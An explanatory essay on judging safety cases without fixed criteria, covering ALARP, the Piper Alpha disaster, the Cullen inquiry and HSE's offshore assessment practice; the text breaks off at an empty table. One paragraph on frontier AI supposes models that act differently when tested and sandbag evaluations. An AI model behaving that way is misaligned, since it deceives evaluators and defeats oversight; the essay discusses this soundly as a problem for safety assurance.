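# Judging safety cases without fixed criteria, from Piper Alpha to frontier AI

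## What a safety case is and what it means to judge one

A safety case is an organised argument that uses evidence to show why a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The company that runs the system (the operator) writes the argument, and a regulator decides whether to accept it. Under most such regimes, the plant may not start up until the regulator accepts the case. The practice began formally in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Britain's offshore oil industry adopted it after explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in 1988, and it has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Since about 2024, researchers and some developers have tried to write safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day.

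Under much safety law, the regulator publishes a list of what an operator must install or do, and an inspector checks for each item. A safety case regime has no such list, or only a short one, so someone at the regulator has to decide whether the operator's argument is good enough. Regulators in different industries rely on quite different things when no rule settles the matter.

### Claim, evidence and argument

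A safety case needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues give this breakdown in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post from Britain's AI Security Institute, and it applies to oil platforms as well as AI models.

Suppose a platform has a compressor room where gas could leak and explode. The operator claims that the detection system will shut off the gas before a leak can form a cloud large enough to wreck the room. Its evidence is a computer model of how gas would drift from the most likely leak points, tests in which the detectors responded within ten seconds, and five years of maintenance records. None of these proves the claim alone, so the operator needs an argument that connects them. It argues that wherever a leak starts, the gas will quickly reach at least two detectors. A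 working detector responds within ten seconds, and the records show that two neighbouring detectors are almost never out of order at the same time, so the operator concludes that the gas supply will close in time.

An assessor, who examines the case on the regulator's behalf, can challenge any part of it. The claim is too narrow if the room can also fill with a toxic gas that these detectors do not sense. The evidence is weaker than it looks if the manufacturer tested clean detectors in a laboratory, since detectors offshore collect salt. The argument is incomplete because it does not show that the shut-off valve will close.

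*The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Penny, Eaton and colleagues, 2001) describes draft British rules for air traffic control software that separate "direct" evidence, which bears on the claim, from "backing" evidence, which gives a reason to trust the direct evidence. The ten-second test results are direct evidence, while a certificate showing that the test equipment was accurate is backing evidence. For the most safety-critical functions, the draft rules also called for a second, independent argument for the same claim, because a single argument can leave something out.

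### One hazard under two kinds of rule

Penny and colleagues use the example of a cliff to explain the two main styles of safety regulation. A prescriptive rule would require a one-metre rail at the edge, while a goal-setting rule would require that people be kept from falling over, without specifying how. Offshore gas detection provides a real example of each.

The United States prescribes specific safety measures. The eCFR's *§ 250.862 Fire and gas-detection systems*, part of the federal code, requires operators to install gas sensors in every production area that is enclosed, inadequately ventilated and classified as hazardous under named industry guidelines. It defines an area as enclosed if walls, floors or ceilings confine it on more than four of its six sides. Ventilation is adequate if it keeps gas from building up past 25 per cent of the lower explosive limit, the lowest concentration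 in air that will ignite. One accepted way is to change all the air every five minutes or to supply one cubic foot of air a minute for each square foot of floor, whichever is more. A room 20 feet by 30 with a 10-foot ceiling holds 6,000 cubic feet, so it needs 1,200 cubic feet of air a minute, which an inspector can check with a tape measure and an airflow meter.

Britain's 1995 regulations on offshore fire and explosion set a goal for the operator, which must take "appropriate measures" to detect fire and other emergencies, including a way to detect and record build-ups of flammable or toxic gas. They don't specify a ventilation figure or where the sensors go. The operator must work out what could go wrong, decide how well its equipment has to perform, and choose the equipment. In its guidance, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, leaves the performance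 standards to the operator and advises setting alarm levels as low as possible but high enough to avoid false alarms. The right level depends on the room, and the inspector has to judge whether the operator's number makes sense there.

The change of style can affect what equipment is installed on a platform. Before 1995, British rules required sprinklers in offshore living quarters. OEUK, the industry's trade body, points out that operators may now manage fires there in other ways, helped by more sensitive smoke detectors, if the measures are appropriate.

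### What each kind of rule asks of the inspector

Prescriptive rules give certainty because the operator knows what it must do and the inspector can confirm it from documents and a site visit. The Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) observes that in American pipeline regulation, looser standards can call for judgment by the inspector and trust in the operator's ability and willingness to comply. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT and a critic of safety cases, argued in a 2014 mailing-list exchange headed *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* that a fixed process also leaves less room for confirmation bias, the habit of noticing only what supports a conclusion already reached. Her reason was that an operator following such a process doesn't get to select what to tell the regulator.

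The drawback of regulating by a list of rules is that it encourages box-ticking. Penny and colleagues argue that an operator that has done everything on the list has met its legal duty, even if the list missed a hazard that later kills someone, and that the blame then falls on whoever wrote the list. Lists also take a long time to write and go out of date. When Britain tried to regulate its offshore industry by detailed rules, it took from 1972 to 1980 to issue them all. Paterson (2011) reports in *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore* that the rules on well control came last, when several of the largest North Sea fields were already producing.

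Companies can also dispute whether a detailed rule applies. In 2009, after the disaster at BP's Texas City refinery, the American workplace regulator proposed $87 million in new fines against the company (Hopkins, 2012, *Explaining "Safety Case"*). Part of the dispute concerned old relief valves that did not meet an industry performance standard. BP answered that the standard was only a "recommended practice", and that existing valves at most other American refineries did not meet it either. Neither reply addresses whether the valves were safe enough. Hopkins, an Australian scholar who favours safety cases, thinks a general duty to reduce risk would have ruled out this defence, because a court would then ask whether BP had done all it reasonably could.

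Goal-setting rules have that advantage, and they let an operator use better technology without waiting for a change in the law. They also require much more of the regulator. An inspector on a site visit now has to check that the controls described in the safety case are in place and working, which takes some understanding of how accidents happen. Hopkins concludes that such regulators need highly educated staff who can talk to a company's risk managers as equals, and that they must pay these staff well above what inspectors usually earn. Without them, acceptance becomes a formality. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", which Feakins and colleagues describe as a bureaucratic exercise that merely confirms what the operator already believed. Operators can struggle too. Penny and colleagues report that after several years of goal-based standards in British defence work, some contractors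 still found it hard to make a reasonable argument.

It is unclear how much weight these pros and cons deserve. The National Academies' *Summary Assessment*, the last chapter of the study published by the Transportation Research Board, finds that claims about the merits of each type are too often anecdotal and that systematic research is lacking. Most real regimes also mix the types. The American gas-detection rule includes specific measurements, but it also gives the local district manager full discretion to demand a detector in any potentially hazardous area. Hopkins calls it a misconception that safety cases do away with prescription, because the operator must name the technical standards it will follow and the regulator can then enforce them.

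Writers even disagree about whether to call safety case regimes prescriptive. Leveson counts the duty to produce a safety case as itself a prescriptive requirement. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* grants this only in a "narrow, academic sense", because the law fixes what topics the document must cover while the operator decides what to argue. The 2018 National Academy of Sciences study falls somewhere between them, grouping safety cases with rules that require a firm to analyse and manage its own risks but do not tell it which hardware to buy. Wilkinson's point is the one that matters in practice to the person judging a safety case, who has to decide whether the content the operator supplies is adequate.

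### As low as reasonably practicable

British law does set a general standard for that decision. The operator must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The courts have read this phrase as requiring more than what is convenient.

The leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required a mine owner to make the roof and sides of every travelling road (an underground passage) secure. An owner who failed could escape liability only by proving that it had not been reasonably practicable to prevent the breach, as CASCAIDr's summary of the case (2017) explains. Lord Justice Asquith described a pair of scales, with the amount of risk on one side and the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", on the other. The owner is excused only by showing "a gross disproportion between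 them", with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice.

The ALARP test is therefore weighted towards safety. In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a measure that costs £2 million and prevents £1 million worth of harm fails. Under ALARP the operator may still have to pay for it, since a cost of twice the benefit may not be grossly disproportionate. The operator must adopt a measure with cost C and safety benefit B unless C is greater than k × B, where k is some number above one. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives a clear case at each extreme. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously would not. For cases in between, k has no fixed value. Elsewhere HSE acknowledges that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on which factors to weigh, though it accepts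 that k should rise with the size of the risk.

The burden of proof lies with the operator, not HSE. To justify leaving out a safety measure, the operator has to show that the sacrifice it requires is grossly disproportionate to the risk. On a strict reading, ignorance about a new technology therefore counts against the operator, because an operator that cannot estimate a risk cannot show that any sacrifice is disproportionate to it.

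In practice, most decisions don't require weighing risk against the sacrifice needed to reduce it. HSE compares the operator's proposal with relevant good practice, meaning the standards it already recognises as satisfying the law for that hazard. An operator that wants to do something else must show that its approach controls the risk at least as well. Where a technology is too new to have established good practice, HSE tells its staff to apply whatever practice exists as far as it goes, then ask what more could be done and weigh risk against sacrifice from first principles. They often do this by professional judgment, without any calculation.

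There are reasons to be careful with *Edwards*, since it was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case, and it predates the 1974 Act under which HSE now works, as SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* notes. Hopkins calls the ALARP standard "inherently vague" and considers the gross disproportion test equally vague. He finds that courts rely on current industry practice to decide what the standard requires, although an operator that follows industry practice can still lose if a safer method was reasonably practicable.

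### Four things that can be missing

"No prescribed criteria" can therefore mean several things, and a regulator that lacks one kind of criterion may well have the others.

- There may be no fixed design rules. Nobody has laid down how many detectors the compressor room needs. This is the normal condition of goal-setting regulation, and recognised good practice usually fills the gap.
- There may be no agreed level of tolerable risk. Everyone can accept the operator's estimate of how often the room will explode and still disagree about whether that is rare enough. HSE discusses limits of tolerability in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which narrows the disagreement without ending it, because an operator inside the limits still has to meet the ALARP test.
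- There may be no agreed methods of analysis. Two engineers with the same leak records can choose different models of how gas spreads and ignites, and come back with different estimates. Unless the profession recognises one of the models, the assessor has to pick.
- There may be no agreement on what counts as evidence. Here people dispute whether an observation supports the claim at all. Software is an old example. Penny and colleagues wanted developers to stop documenting how hard they had tried and start showing how the product behaves, yet they also held that testing alone is convincing only for claims of up to roughly 100,000 hours between failures. Someone who needs a stronger claim than that has to find another kind of support, and others may not accept it.

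The comparison of offshore oil, nuclear power, military aviation and frontier AI in the sections that follow runs along these four lines.

Alignment makes evidence of safety especially hard to judge for frontier AI. A model is aligned if it pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is testing it. Regulators have to consider how it acts outside tests, because a model that can tell a test from real use might behave well in one and badly in the other. Good test results would then be weak evidence of safety. A gas detector may fail its test or fall out of calibration, but it can't detect that it is being tested and act differently. Buhl and colleagues list among their open questions whether future models could "sandbag" evaluations, or deliberately underperform on them. Experts also still disagree about what would show that a model is aligned.

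## Piper Alpha and the Cullen inquiry

Piper Alpha was a platform in the North Sea, about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen. Occidental Petroleum began producing oil there in 1976 and later added gas, and pipelines connected the platform to three others (Tartan, Claymore and MCP-01). On the night of 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the platform, and 167 men died. A week later the government appointed Lord Cullen, a senior Scottish judge, to find out why and to recommend how to prevent similar accidents. The offshore safety case comes from his report, which the government published on 12 November 1990.

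Cullen had little physical evidence because most of the equipment stayed on the seabed, and key witnesses had died. His account of the first leak is therefore the explanation he thought most likely.

### The night of 6 July

The platform had two pumps, A and B, for condensate, a liquid (here mainly propane) that separates out of natural gas. One pump could run while the other stood by. Sylvester-Evans (1990), in *Piper Alpha lessons for life cycle safety management*, summarises evidence that Occidental had decided to shut down pump A because a coupling was vibrating badly, and to do the pump's two-yearly maintenance at the same time. On 6 July fitters also removed the pump's pressure safety valve for recertification and closed the open pipe with a blank flange, a metal disc fixed over the end.

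A permit-to-work system should have stopped anyone from starting a pump in that state. Such a system requires a written permit for any work on equipment, and the permit shows everyone else that the equipment is out of use. Piper Alpha had one permit for the overhaul of pump A and another for its valve. The fitters had not put the valve back when the day shift ended at six o'clock, and the night shift never learned that it was missing. At about 9.45 pm pump B stopped. The night crew found the overhaul permit for pump A but not the valve's permit. They saw that the overhaul had barely begun and tried to start the pump. The flange leaked, and at about ten o'clock the condensate exploded. The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha* reports that the inquiry's most likely figure for the leak was only 30 kilograms over thirty seconds.

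A man had already died on Piper Alpha in September 1987 after the same permit system broke down. The Department of Energy, which then regulated offshore safety, investigated and had Occidental prosecuted and fined. The conviction settled who was to blame for that accident, but the permit system changed little. Cullen found that managers had been too easily satisfied with it. According to Vielvoye (1990), who covered the report for the Oil & Gas Journal, they took the absence of reported problems as a sign that all was well.

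The explosion knocked out the main power supply and wrecked the control room, which stood next to the gas compression module. The walls between them could resist fire but not a blast, because Occidental had built the platform for oil alone. Regulations made in 1974 required a certifying authority to check an installation's design and construction against published guidance. Paterson reports that Cullen thought such detailed rules suited single components better than the risks that arise when components interact. The Piper Alpha disaster arose from such an interaction.

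Piper Alpha had the fire-fighting equipment covered by the 1978 regulations, but the platform's practice was to switch its diesel fire pumps to manual start whenever divers were in the water, so that the intakes could not suck a diver in. An audit had recommended changing this practice. On the night of the disaster, nobody could reach the pumps to start them. Vielvoye notes that water might not have helped much anyway, because scale had blocked many of the nozzles, a fault Occidental had long known about.

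The fire then reached the gas risers, the sections of pipeline that climb from the seabed to the platform. The platform held about 80 tonnes of oil and gas in its process equipment, while the three gas pipelines held close to 2,000 tonnes. SPE's *Process Safety* attributes the scale of the disaster mainly to those pipelines, which burst one after another and sent flames some 200 metres high. The managers of the neighbouring platforms Tartan and Claymore kept pumping because they were unsure whether they had authority to stop. The pipelines had shutdown valves, but some were placed where an explosion could disable them, and no regulation yet governed their location. Cullen also considered the existing arrangements between neighbouring platforms inadequate, and asked for a new regulation requiring operators to have a procedure for stopping production when a connected platform is in trouble.

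Of the 226 men on board, 165 died, along with two rescuers. Most of the dead were in the living quarters, waiting to be evacuated, but the fire had made it impossible to use helicopters or lifeboats. Most of the 61 survivors climbed down ropes and hoses or jumped. The law required every installation to have a manager with powers like those of a ship's master, and regulations of 1976 and 1977 covered emergency procedures and life-saving appliances. But Cullen found that Piper Alpha's manager took "no initiative in an attempt to save life". More men might have lived if someone had told them to leave the quarters by any means they could.

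Occidental's staff on Piper Alpha often ignored the company's own permit procedure. The Labour MP Frank Dobson told the Commons that the company must have broken the rules if they meant anything, although no prosecution followed. But the rules allowed the position of the riser valves. So the disaster counts against both the content of the rules and how the Department of Energy checked compliance.

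### The regime before 1988

When Britain opened its continental shelf to exploration in 1964, it borrowed the licence terms it already used on land. These obliged companies to follow the minister's safety instructions, and the minister told them to follow an oil industry code of practice. In December 1965 the drilling rig *Sea Gem* sank, killing thirteen people. The minister could penalise companies only by revoking their licences, so the inquiry into the sinking called for a statutory code with credible penalties. Paterson finds this contradictory, because the code would consist of generalisations, and the same inquiry had warned that in so large and complex an industry these "could well be both inapt and dangerous".

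The Mineral Workings (Offshore Installations) Act 1971 gave ministers the power to write that code, which they did in eleven sets of regulations. The first regulations to deal with the substance of health and safety at work appeared in 1976, more than a decade after *Sea Gem*. The regulator later admitted that it had prepared them "hurriedly".

By then the government had changed its mind about safety law on land. A committee under Lord Robens, reporting in 1972, counted 30 Acts and 500 sets of regulations on safety at work and concluded that there was too much law. It thought so many rules led people to see safety as the government's job. The rules also focused on the physical surroundings of work and neglected the workforce and its systems of working. Robens wanted one Act setting out general duties, regulations that stated objectives wherever practicable, and codes of practice for the detail.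 Parliament adopted most of this in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, and HSE was set up to enforce it.

In 1977 the government extended the general duties of the 1974 Act to the North Sea but kept the detailed regulations made under the 1971 Act, so both systems applied offshore. The Department of Energy's Petroleum Engineering Division enforced both, acting as HSE's agent for the 1974 Act. The department also licensed exploration and production.

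A second committee, under J. H. Burgoyne, could have settled this after a blowout on the Norwegian platform Ekofisk Bravo in 1977. Its 1980 report recommended leaving the department in charge, but two members dissented and raised the "possibility of shared values and membership of closed groups" between regulator and industry. Ten years later the parties were still arguing about what Burgoyne had recommended. According to Hansard (1990), the official record of Parliament, Dobson said the committee had called for goal-setting under a single agency and that the government had done virtually nothing about it. John Wakeham, the energy secretary, replied that the government had accepted the majority's view that safety should stay with his department. Both accounts can be true, because the majority wanted the department to be the single agency.

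### Cullen on the inspectors and their department

Inspectors from the Department of Energy visited Piper Alpha in June 1987 and again in June 1988, weeks before the disaster. Cullen compared their findings with the evidence he had heard and called the inspections "superficial to the point of being of little use as a test of safety". He allowed for inspectors only sampling a platform, but still found that they had missed clear-cut deficiencies that were easy to discover.

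Staffing was part of the explanation. Dobson put it to Wakeham that eight full-time field inspectors had covered 217 installations, and that nine of the safety section's 46 posts were vacant. Wakeham answered that the number of inspectors had doubled since 1980 to 60, but did not address the figure of eight. Cullen accepted that persistent undermanning and poor guidance had done damage, but he doubted "in a fundamental sense" whether this type of inspection could ever assess how well an operator managed safety. An inspector who walks round a platform checking equipment sees its condition that day. Doubling the number of visits would not necessarily have exposed the failures on Piper Alpha, which were in how one shift told the next about a missing valve and how managers satisfied themselves that permits worked.

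Cullen was milder about the department's alleged bias towards production than many later accounts suggest. Wakeham told the Commons that Cullen had found no evidence of the department putting production before safety, and that he had not based the transfer to HSE on the question of independence. Wakeham was defending his own department, but any member could check his account against the report, which was published that day. Charles Woolfson, a Glasgow academic who became the new regime's most persistent critic, stressed a different finding, which does not imply a bias towards production. *Five years later, they are still in peril on the sea* (Woolfson 1993) recalls that critics had long objected to one department handling both production and safety, and quotes Cullen's view that the department's attachment to narrow rules had held back offshore safety by "many years".

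### Why the operator writes the argument

Cullen made 106 recommendations, and the government immediately accepted all of them. The first, as quoted in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that the law should require every operator to write "a Safety Case in respect of each of its installations". The case had to demonstrate that the company had an adequate system for managing safety, that it had identified and controlled the major hazards, and that people could shelter and then escape in an emergency. Goal-setting regulations would replace the old ones on construction, fire-fighting, life-saving and emergency procedures. Responsibility would pass to a separate division of HSE with its own specialist inspectors.

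Manufacturers on land that used certain dangerous substances had already had to write safety cases since 1984, a response to the explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in 1974 and the release of dioxin at Seveso in Italy in 1976. The offshore operators' association had itself proposed formal safety assessments and a single regulator to the inquiry, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Industry Embraces Cullen Report Recommendations*.

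Cullen's main reason was that only the operator controls what happens on a platform from day to day. A regulator, he wrote, "cannot be expected to assume direct responsibility for the on-going management of safety". He also thought the old rules had encouraged box-ticking and discouraged sound innovations.

Cullen gave another reason in a lecture some years later. *The Development of Safety Legislation* (Cullen, 1996) begins with Hartley Colliery, where in 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke and blocked the mine's only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Two years later the law required every seam to have at least two shafts or outlets. That was a good rule because every mine had the same danger and there was one obvious remedy. But a major accident at a chemical works or on a platform usually happens when several things go wrong together, and the same combination is unlikely to occur twice.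 A rule written after the last accident may therefore do little to prevent the next, so someone has to examine each plant for combinations that have not happened yet.

An obvious worry about safety cases is that they rely on operators to judge their own installations, and Occidental, the operator of Piper Alpha, had judged its platform safe. According to Energy Voice, Cullen later said that Occidental's management had rejected subsea valves and fireproofing as impractical and "merely relied on a qualitative opinion" about the hazards. To control how operators made these judgments, Cullen proposed requiring them to carry out a systematic assessment, with calculated risks where necessary, and to audit their own performance afterwards. The regulator would review those audits and carry out its own where it saw a need.

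In *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*, Tony Barrell, the first head of HSE's Offshore Safety Division, describes writing a safety case as a way for managers to understand the risks of their own installation. He puts this benefit ahead of the safety case's use to inspectors. Managers gain that understanding only if they do the analysis themselves.

Cullen also went further than the onshore rules, under which HSE could demand more information but did not formally accept or reject a safety case. Offshore operators would need HSE's acceptance. Some in the industry disliked this. Barrell thought it would be inconsistent to make a company demonstrate that its arrangements were adequate and then not say whether it had succeeded. He added that offshore workers needed the extra assurance because they were isolated and exposed.

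### What Cullen wanted fixed

Cullen never proposed abolishing detailed rules. In the 1996 lecture, he says the right mix depends on whether a safety objective must be achieved "only in one particular way", in which case the law may as well specify that way.

The clearest example came before his report. Soon after the disaster, the government ordered operators to fit emergency shutdown valves on pipelines, or move existing ones, as close as possible to the waterline by 31 December 1990. Twelve days before the deadline, according to Hansard (1990), operators had fitted more than 134 valves. They had applied for temporary exemptions for another 53, and the minister had allowed 25, with conditions such as lower pipeline pressure. Nobody had to assess an argument about whether the valves were a good idea, and inspectors had discretion only over the timetable.

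Many of the recommendations about escape were nearly as specific. Lifeboats had to hold 150 per cent of the people on board, and life rafts another 100 per cent. Each person was to have a survival suit, a life jacket, a torch, fireproof gloves and a smokehood good for at least ten minutes. Standby vessels needed two fast rescue craft and at least two searchlights. On a platform with 200 people, an inspector can count the lifeboat places and check that there are at least 300.

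Cullen wanted every installation to have a temporary safe refuge, where people could survive while their managers assessed an emergency and prepared to evacuate. It would normally be the living quarters, protected from fire and smoke and with its own emergency power, because people had been trapped in the quarters on Piper Alpha. The refuge was compulsory, but the operator had to show in the safety case that its refuge was good enough, so someone still had to judge how much protection that platform needed.

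Cullen left other matters entirely to the operator. The industry had expected him to demand isolation valves on the seabed, beyond the reach of a platform fire. He did not immediately require them, but asked each operator to show that it had dealt adequately with the hazards from its pipelines. He also did not want a standard permit-to-work system, although the failure of Piper Alpha's system had started the disaster. He asked companies to harmonise details such as permit colours, and said every system should include locking and tagging isolation valves.

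### From the report to the statute book

HSE took over in April 1991 with about 100 offshore staff. A year later it had 226, including 108 inspectors, and Barrell was aiming for about 400 by April 1994. The government evidently accepted that judging safety cases would cost more than the old inspections, and it promised to raise the division's annual budget from £13 million to £35 million over four years.

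The Offshore Safety Act 1992, which became law that March, applied the whole of the 1974 Act to the North Sea and let ministers replace the old regulations with goal-setting ones. *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1992) followed in November and came into force on 31 May 1993. The transitional period for existing installations ended on 30 November 1995. From then on it was unlawful to operate any installation in British waters without a safety case that HSE had accepted.

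The 1992 regulations required a case to demonstrate that the management system was adequate to secure compliance with the law and that there were proper arrangements for audit. It also had to demonstrate that the operator had identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, evaluated the risks and reduced them to the ALARP level. The operator had to revise the case as often as necessary and resubmit it every three years. Once HSE had accepted the case, the operator committed an offence if it did not follow the procedures described in it. Cullen called this "self-regulation fenced with criminal sanctions".

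The government introduced new goal-setting regulations on management, fire and explosion, pipelines, and the design of installations and wells between 1995 and 1998. In March 1996, with the main ones in place, it told Parliament that it had reformed offshore safety law in the way Cullen set out.

Ministers have since replaced the safety case regulations twice. HSE had come to think that operators saw the 1992 version as too bureaucratic and that each three-yearly resubmission achieved less than the one before. The 2005 regulations, in force from April 2006, therefore replaced resubmission with a thorough review at least every five years. They also required each case to summarise how the operator had consulted its workforce. The 2015 regulations implemented a European directive adopted after the Deepwater Horizon blowout in the Gulf of Mexico. Killalea recounts in *Piper Alpha 25 years on*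 that the directive's drafters used the British system as their blueprint.

### Woolfson's objection

Woolfson, who did not want the old regime back, wrote in 1993 that Cullen had dragged "a reluctant industry by the scruff of its neck" into modern safety management. But he complained that companies almost immediately began to challenge the temporary safe refuge, which by one estimate could cost them £1.5 billion.

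By the middle of the decade, Woolfson and his colleagues had published a study of the industry, *Paying for the Piper*, and he was making a broader charge. In an article for Times Higher Education, he argued that operators resisted any regulation with specific targets by calling it "old-fashioned" and "prescriptive", then used the language of goal-setting to win wide discretion over safety. He said the industry had in effect vetoed successive batches of regulations in negotiation with HSE, and he cited confidential correspondence between the operators' association and government officials about which rules to cut. He also thought enforcement was weak. After inspectors found serious maintenance failings on Piper Bravo, another North Sea platform, HSE asked its owners for a written reply within 28 days.

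Woolfson also doubted that anyone outside management could challenge a safety case. Workers who raised safety problems risked having "not required back" put on their files, and trade unions had not been given the technical language they would need to audit a case. Ministers answered part of this. Every offshore worker could vote for safety representatives, and a 1992 Act protected those representatives from dismissal for carrying out that role, although Woolfson thought a determined employer would still find a way to dismiss them.

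Wakeham gave the government's general defence of goal-setting in the Commons in March 1991. He said that installations varied too much for anyone to write a rule for every situation, and that trying to do so would obstruct better technology (Hansard, 1991). This is a fair reply to someone who wants a complete rulebook, but Woolfson's point was narrower. He argued that companies were using the same reasoning to oppose particular duties that could have been written down.

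HSE's own study, *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), drew on interviews that Aberdeen University researchers carried out at 21 companies. Managers broadly supported the regime, and the researchers found little sign of reluctant compliance. HSE estimated that the industry would have spent between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion on complying by the end of 1995, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that goal-setting let companies do as they pleased. Yet the managers' most common worry about the new regime was a return to prescription, which they raised mostly about the 1995 regulations on fire and explosion. That fits Woolfson's account of what the industry wanted, but it does not show that the industry got it or that platforms were less safe as a result.

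The dispute over the refuge shows how much discretion HSE would allow. Operators complained that its draft guidance was too prescriptive and written for large production platforms. Barrell conceded that a small or unmanned installation might need something different, and promised that HSE would be responsive to any operator with a convincing case. Some in the industry concluded that there should be no minimum standards and that everything should be negotiable. Barrell refused, saying that Cullen had wanted acceptance standards tough enough to force improvement.

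## How the British offshore regulator decides whether to accept a safety case

Suppose an operator wants to start producing oil from a new North Sea platform with 50 people on board. The operator submits a safety case to the Offshore Major Accident Regulator, a partnership between HSE and the government's offshore environmental regulator. HSE judges the safety side.

### What the case must contain

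*The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015) require the operator to demonstrate much the same things about its management system and its control of major accident hazards as the 1992 regulations did. The operator must also show that it manages its contractors properly.

HSE publishes the principles it uses to judge whether these demonstrations succeed in *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)*. The 2006 edition has 36 principles, and most concern the quality of the operator's reasoning. The operator should search for hazards systematically and explain why its method suits the platform. It should consider failures in combination, such as a gas leak followed by a valve that does not close. It should pay particular attention to people who face much more risk than average, and it must not divide a large risk into pieces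 so small that each looks trivial. If safety depends on somebody doing a task in an emergency, the case should show that they could do it reliably.

The operator may assess risks with or without numbers, as long as it explains the choice. The 1992 regulations required quantified risk assessment, which estimates how often each kind of accident will happen and how many people it will kill. The 2005 regulations dropped that requirement, although HSE still expects calculations where they help.

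### Who reads it

The Offshore Major Accident Regulator's *Framework Diagram* (2021) allows 180 days to assess a safety case for a production platform and 90 for a drilling rig or a major change to an existing case. In the first fifteen days, the regulator reviews the submission as a whole and sends it back if it is unlikely to be accepted. A manager then gives each specialist written instructions on which parts to assess. HSE has templates for more than a dozen specialisms, including corrosion, wells, human factors and diving.

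A specialist who finds a problem writes an "assessment issue", and the operator has to reply formally. On the invented platform, the fire and explosion specialist might ask why there is no blast wall between the compressor room and the living quarters. The operator can supply a missing analysis, add the wall or argue that the platform does not need one. For a production platform, specialists have until day 85 to raise issues, and they can send back an answer that doesn't satisfy them. The assessment manager uses their conclusions to write a recommendation, and a separate decision maker accepts or refuses the case in the last five days.

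The regulator has written procedures for differences of professional judgement between assessors and for finely balanced decisions. It evidently expects competent specialists to disagree sometimes about the same case.

Operators have changed their installations in response to assessors' concerns. In the early years HSE set out its concerns in notes and ranked them. An operator had to resolve Level 1 concerns before HSE would accept the safety case, and Level 2 concerns might prevent acceptance. By the end of March 1995, HSE had issued 13 notes at Level 1 and 575 at Level 2. In a limited sample, almost 45 per cent of the notes were about engineering, 40 per cent were about the analysis of hazards and risks, and the rest were about management. Among other changes, operators installed or modified equipment and gave escape routes better protection from fire.

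The regulator has limited time for each case. When the 2015 regulations replaced the 2005 ones, 72 companies had to bring 320 installations under the new rules. *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)* (Burger, 2019), the evidence paper for HSE's review of those regulations, puts the regulator's charges for these assessments at about £2.6 million. That is roughly £8,100 for each installation, which even at an illustrative £100 an hour would pay for about 81 hours, shared among all the specialists. Companies spent about £43 million on the same exercise, more than sixteen times the regulator's charges. These installations already had accepted cases, so a first assessment should take longer. Even then, an assessor can repeat only a small part of the operator's work.

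The regulator saves time by telling specialists that they do not need to reassess anything it has already accepted. This is sensible for a case that changes a little every few years, but an error missed in the first assessment can go unnoticed in all the later ones.

### What acceptance means

*The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, HSE's guidance for its inspectors, describes acceptance as "a matter of professional judgement". Acceptance means that the case contains the required information and that HSE finds it a reasoned argument for health and safety, but it "does not mean that the installation is safe". Where the law requires an operator to "demonstrate" something, HSE takes this to mean "show", not "prove". It tells inspectors that prima facie information should be enough, and that they should use their judgement instead of scrutinising everything.

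HSE does not verify a safety case's contents before accepting it. It bases its decision on what the operator wrote and how the operator answered questions, so it treats a deliberately misleading case as a serious offence. The guidance was written for the 2005 regulations, but HSE describes the principles as broadly the same under the 2015 ones.

HSE's legal adviser has approved three grounds on which an inspector can reasonably find a case unacceptable:

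- The case lacks factual information that the regulations require.
- There is prima facie evidence of a breach of safety law that is more than trivial, and the case has no plan to put it right.
- One of the required demonstrations is deficient. The management system may be unlikely to secure compliance, for instance, or the hazard analysis may be too weak to support the decisions that rest on it. A demonstration is also deficient if "further risk reduction measures are reasonably practicable".

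That last test is the most demanding for an assessor, who has to answer the ALARP question, not just confirm that the operator has addressed it. This seems to conflict with the advice to avoid extensive scrutiny, since it's hard to see how anyone could tell whether the platform needs a blast wall without looking closely at the compressor room.

An operator can appeal to the Secretary of State under the 2015 regulations if HSE refuses its safety case, orders it to revise an existing case, or suspends one. HSE's decision stands during the appeal, so a new platform stays shut while the minister considers it. For oil and gas, the competent authority that made the decision is legally HSE and the Secretary of State acting jointly, so the appeal goes to an office that formally took part in the decision. Operators therefore have good reason to settle assessment issues before an appeal is needed.

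### An ALARP judgment with numbers

The argument over the blast wall can be worked through with illustrative figures. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill all 50 people on board. The platform will operate for 20 years, and the wall would remove the risk completely. The expected number of deaths that the wall prevents is

1/10,000 × 50 × 20 = 0.1.

If preventing one death is worth £2 million, the wall's benefit is £200,000. With a disproportion factor of 10, the operator must build it unless it costs more than £2 million.

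HSE's published figures give a lower ceiling. Its 2006 principles value a life at £1 million and treat 6 as the minimum factor for offshore cost-benefit analysis, so the ceiling is 0.1 × £1 million × 6, or £600,000. A wall costing £1.5 million is therefore compulsory under the first set of values but optional under HSE's. Prices have risen considerably since the £1 million figure was set, so a higher value would be reasonable today. HSE also acknowledges that there is no agreed standard for the factor and leaves operators to use a higher one where appropriate, for example in a very novel design.

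The result changes even more if the probability is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

| Yearly chance of the explosion | Expected deaths over 20 years | Ceiling at £2 million × 10 | Ceiling at £1 million × 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
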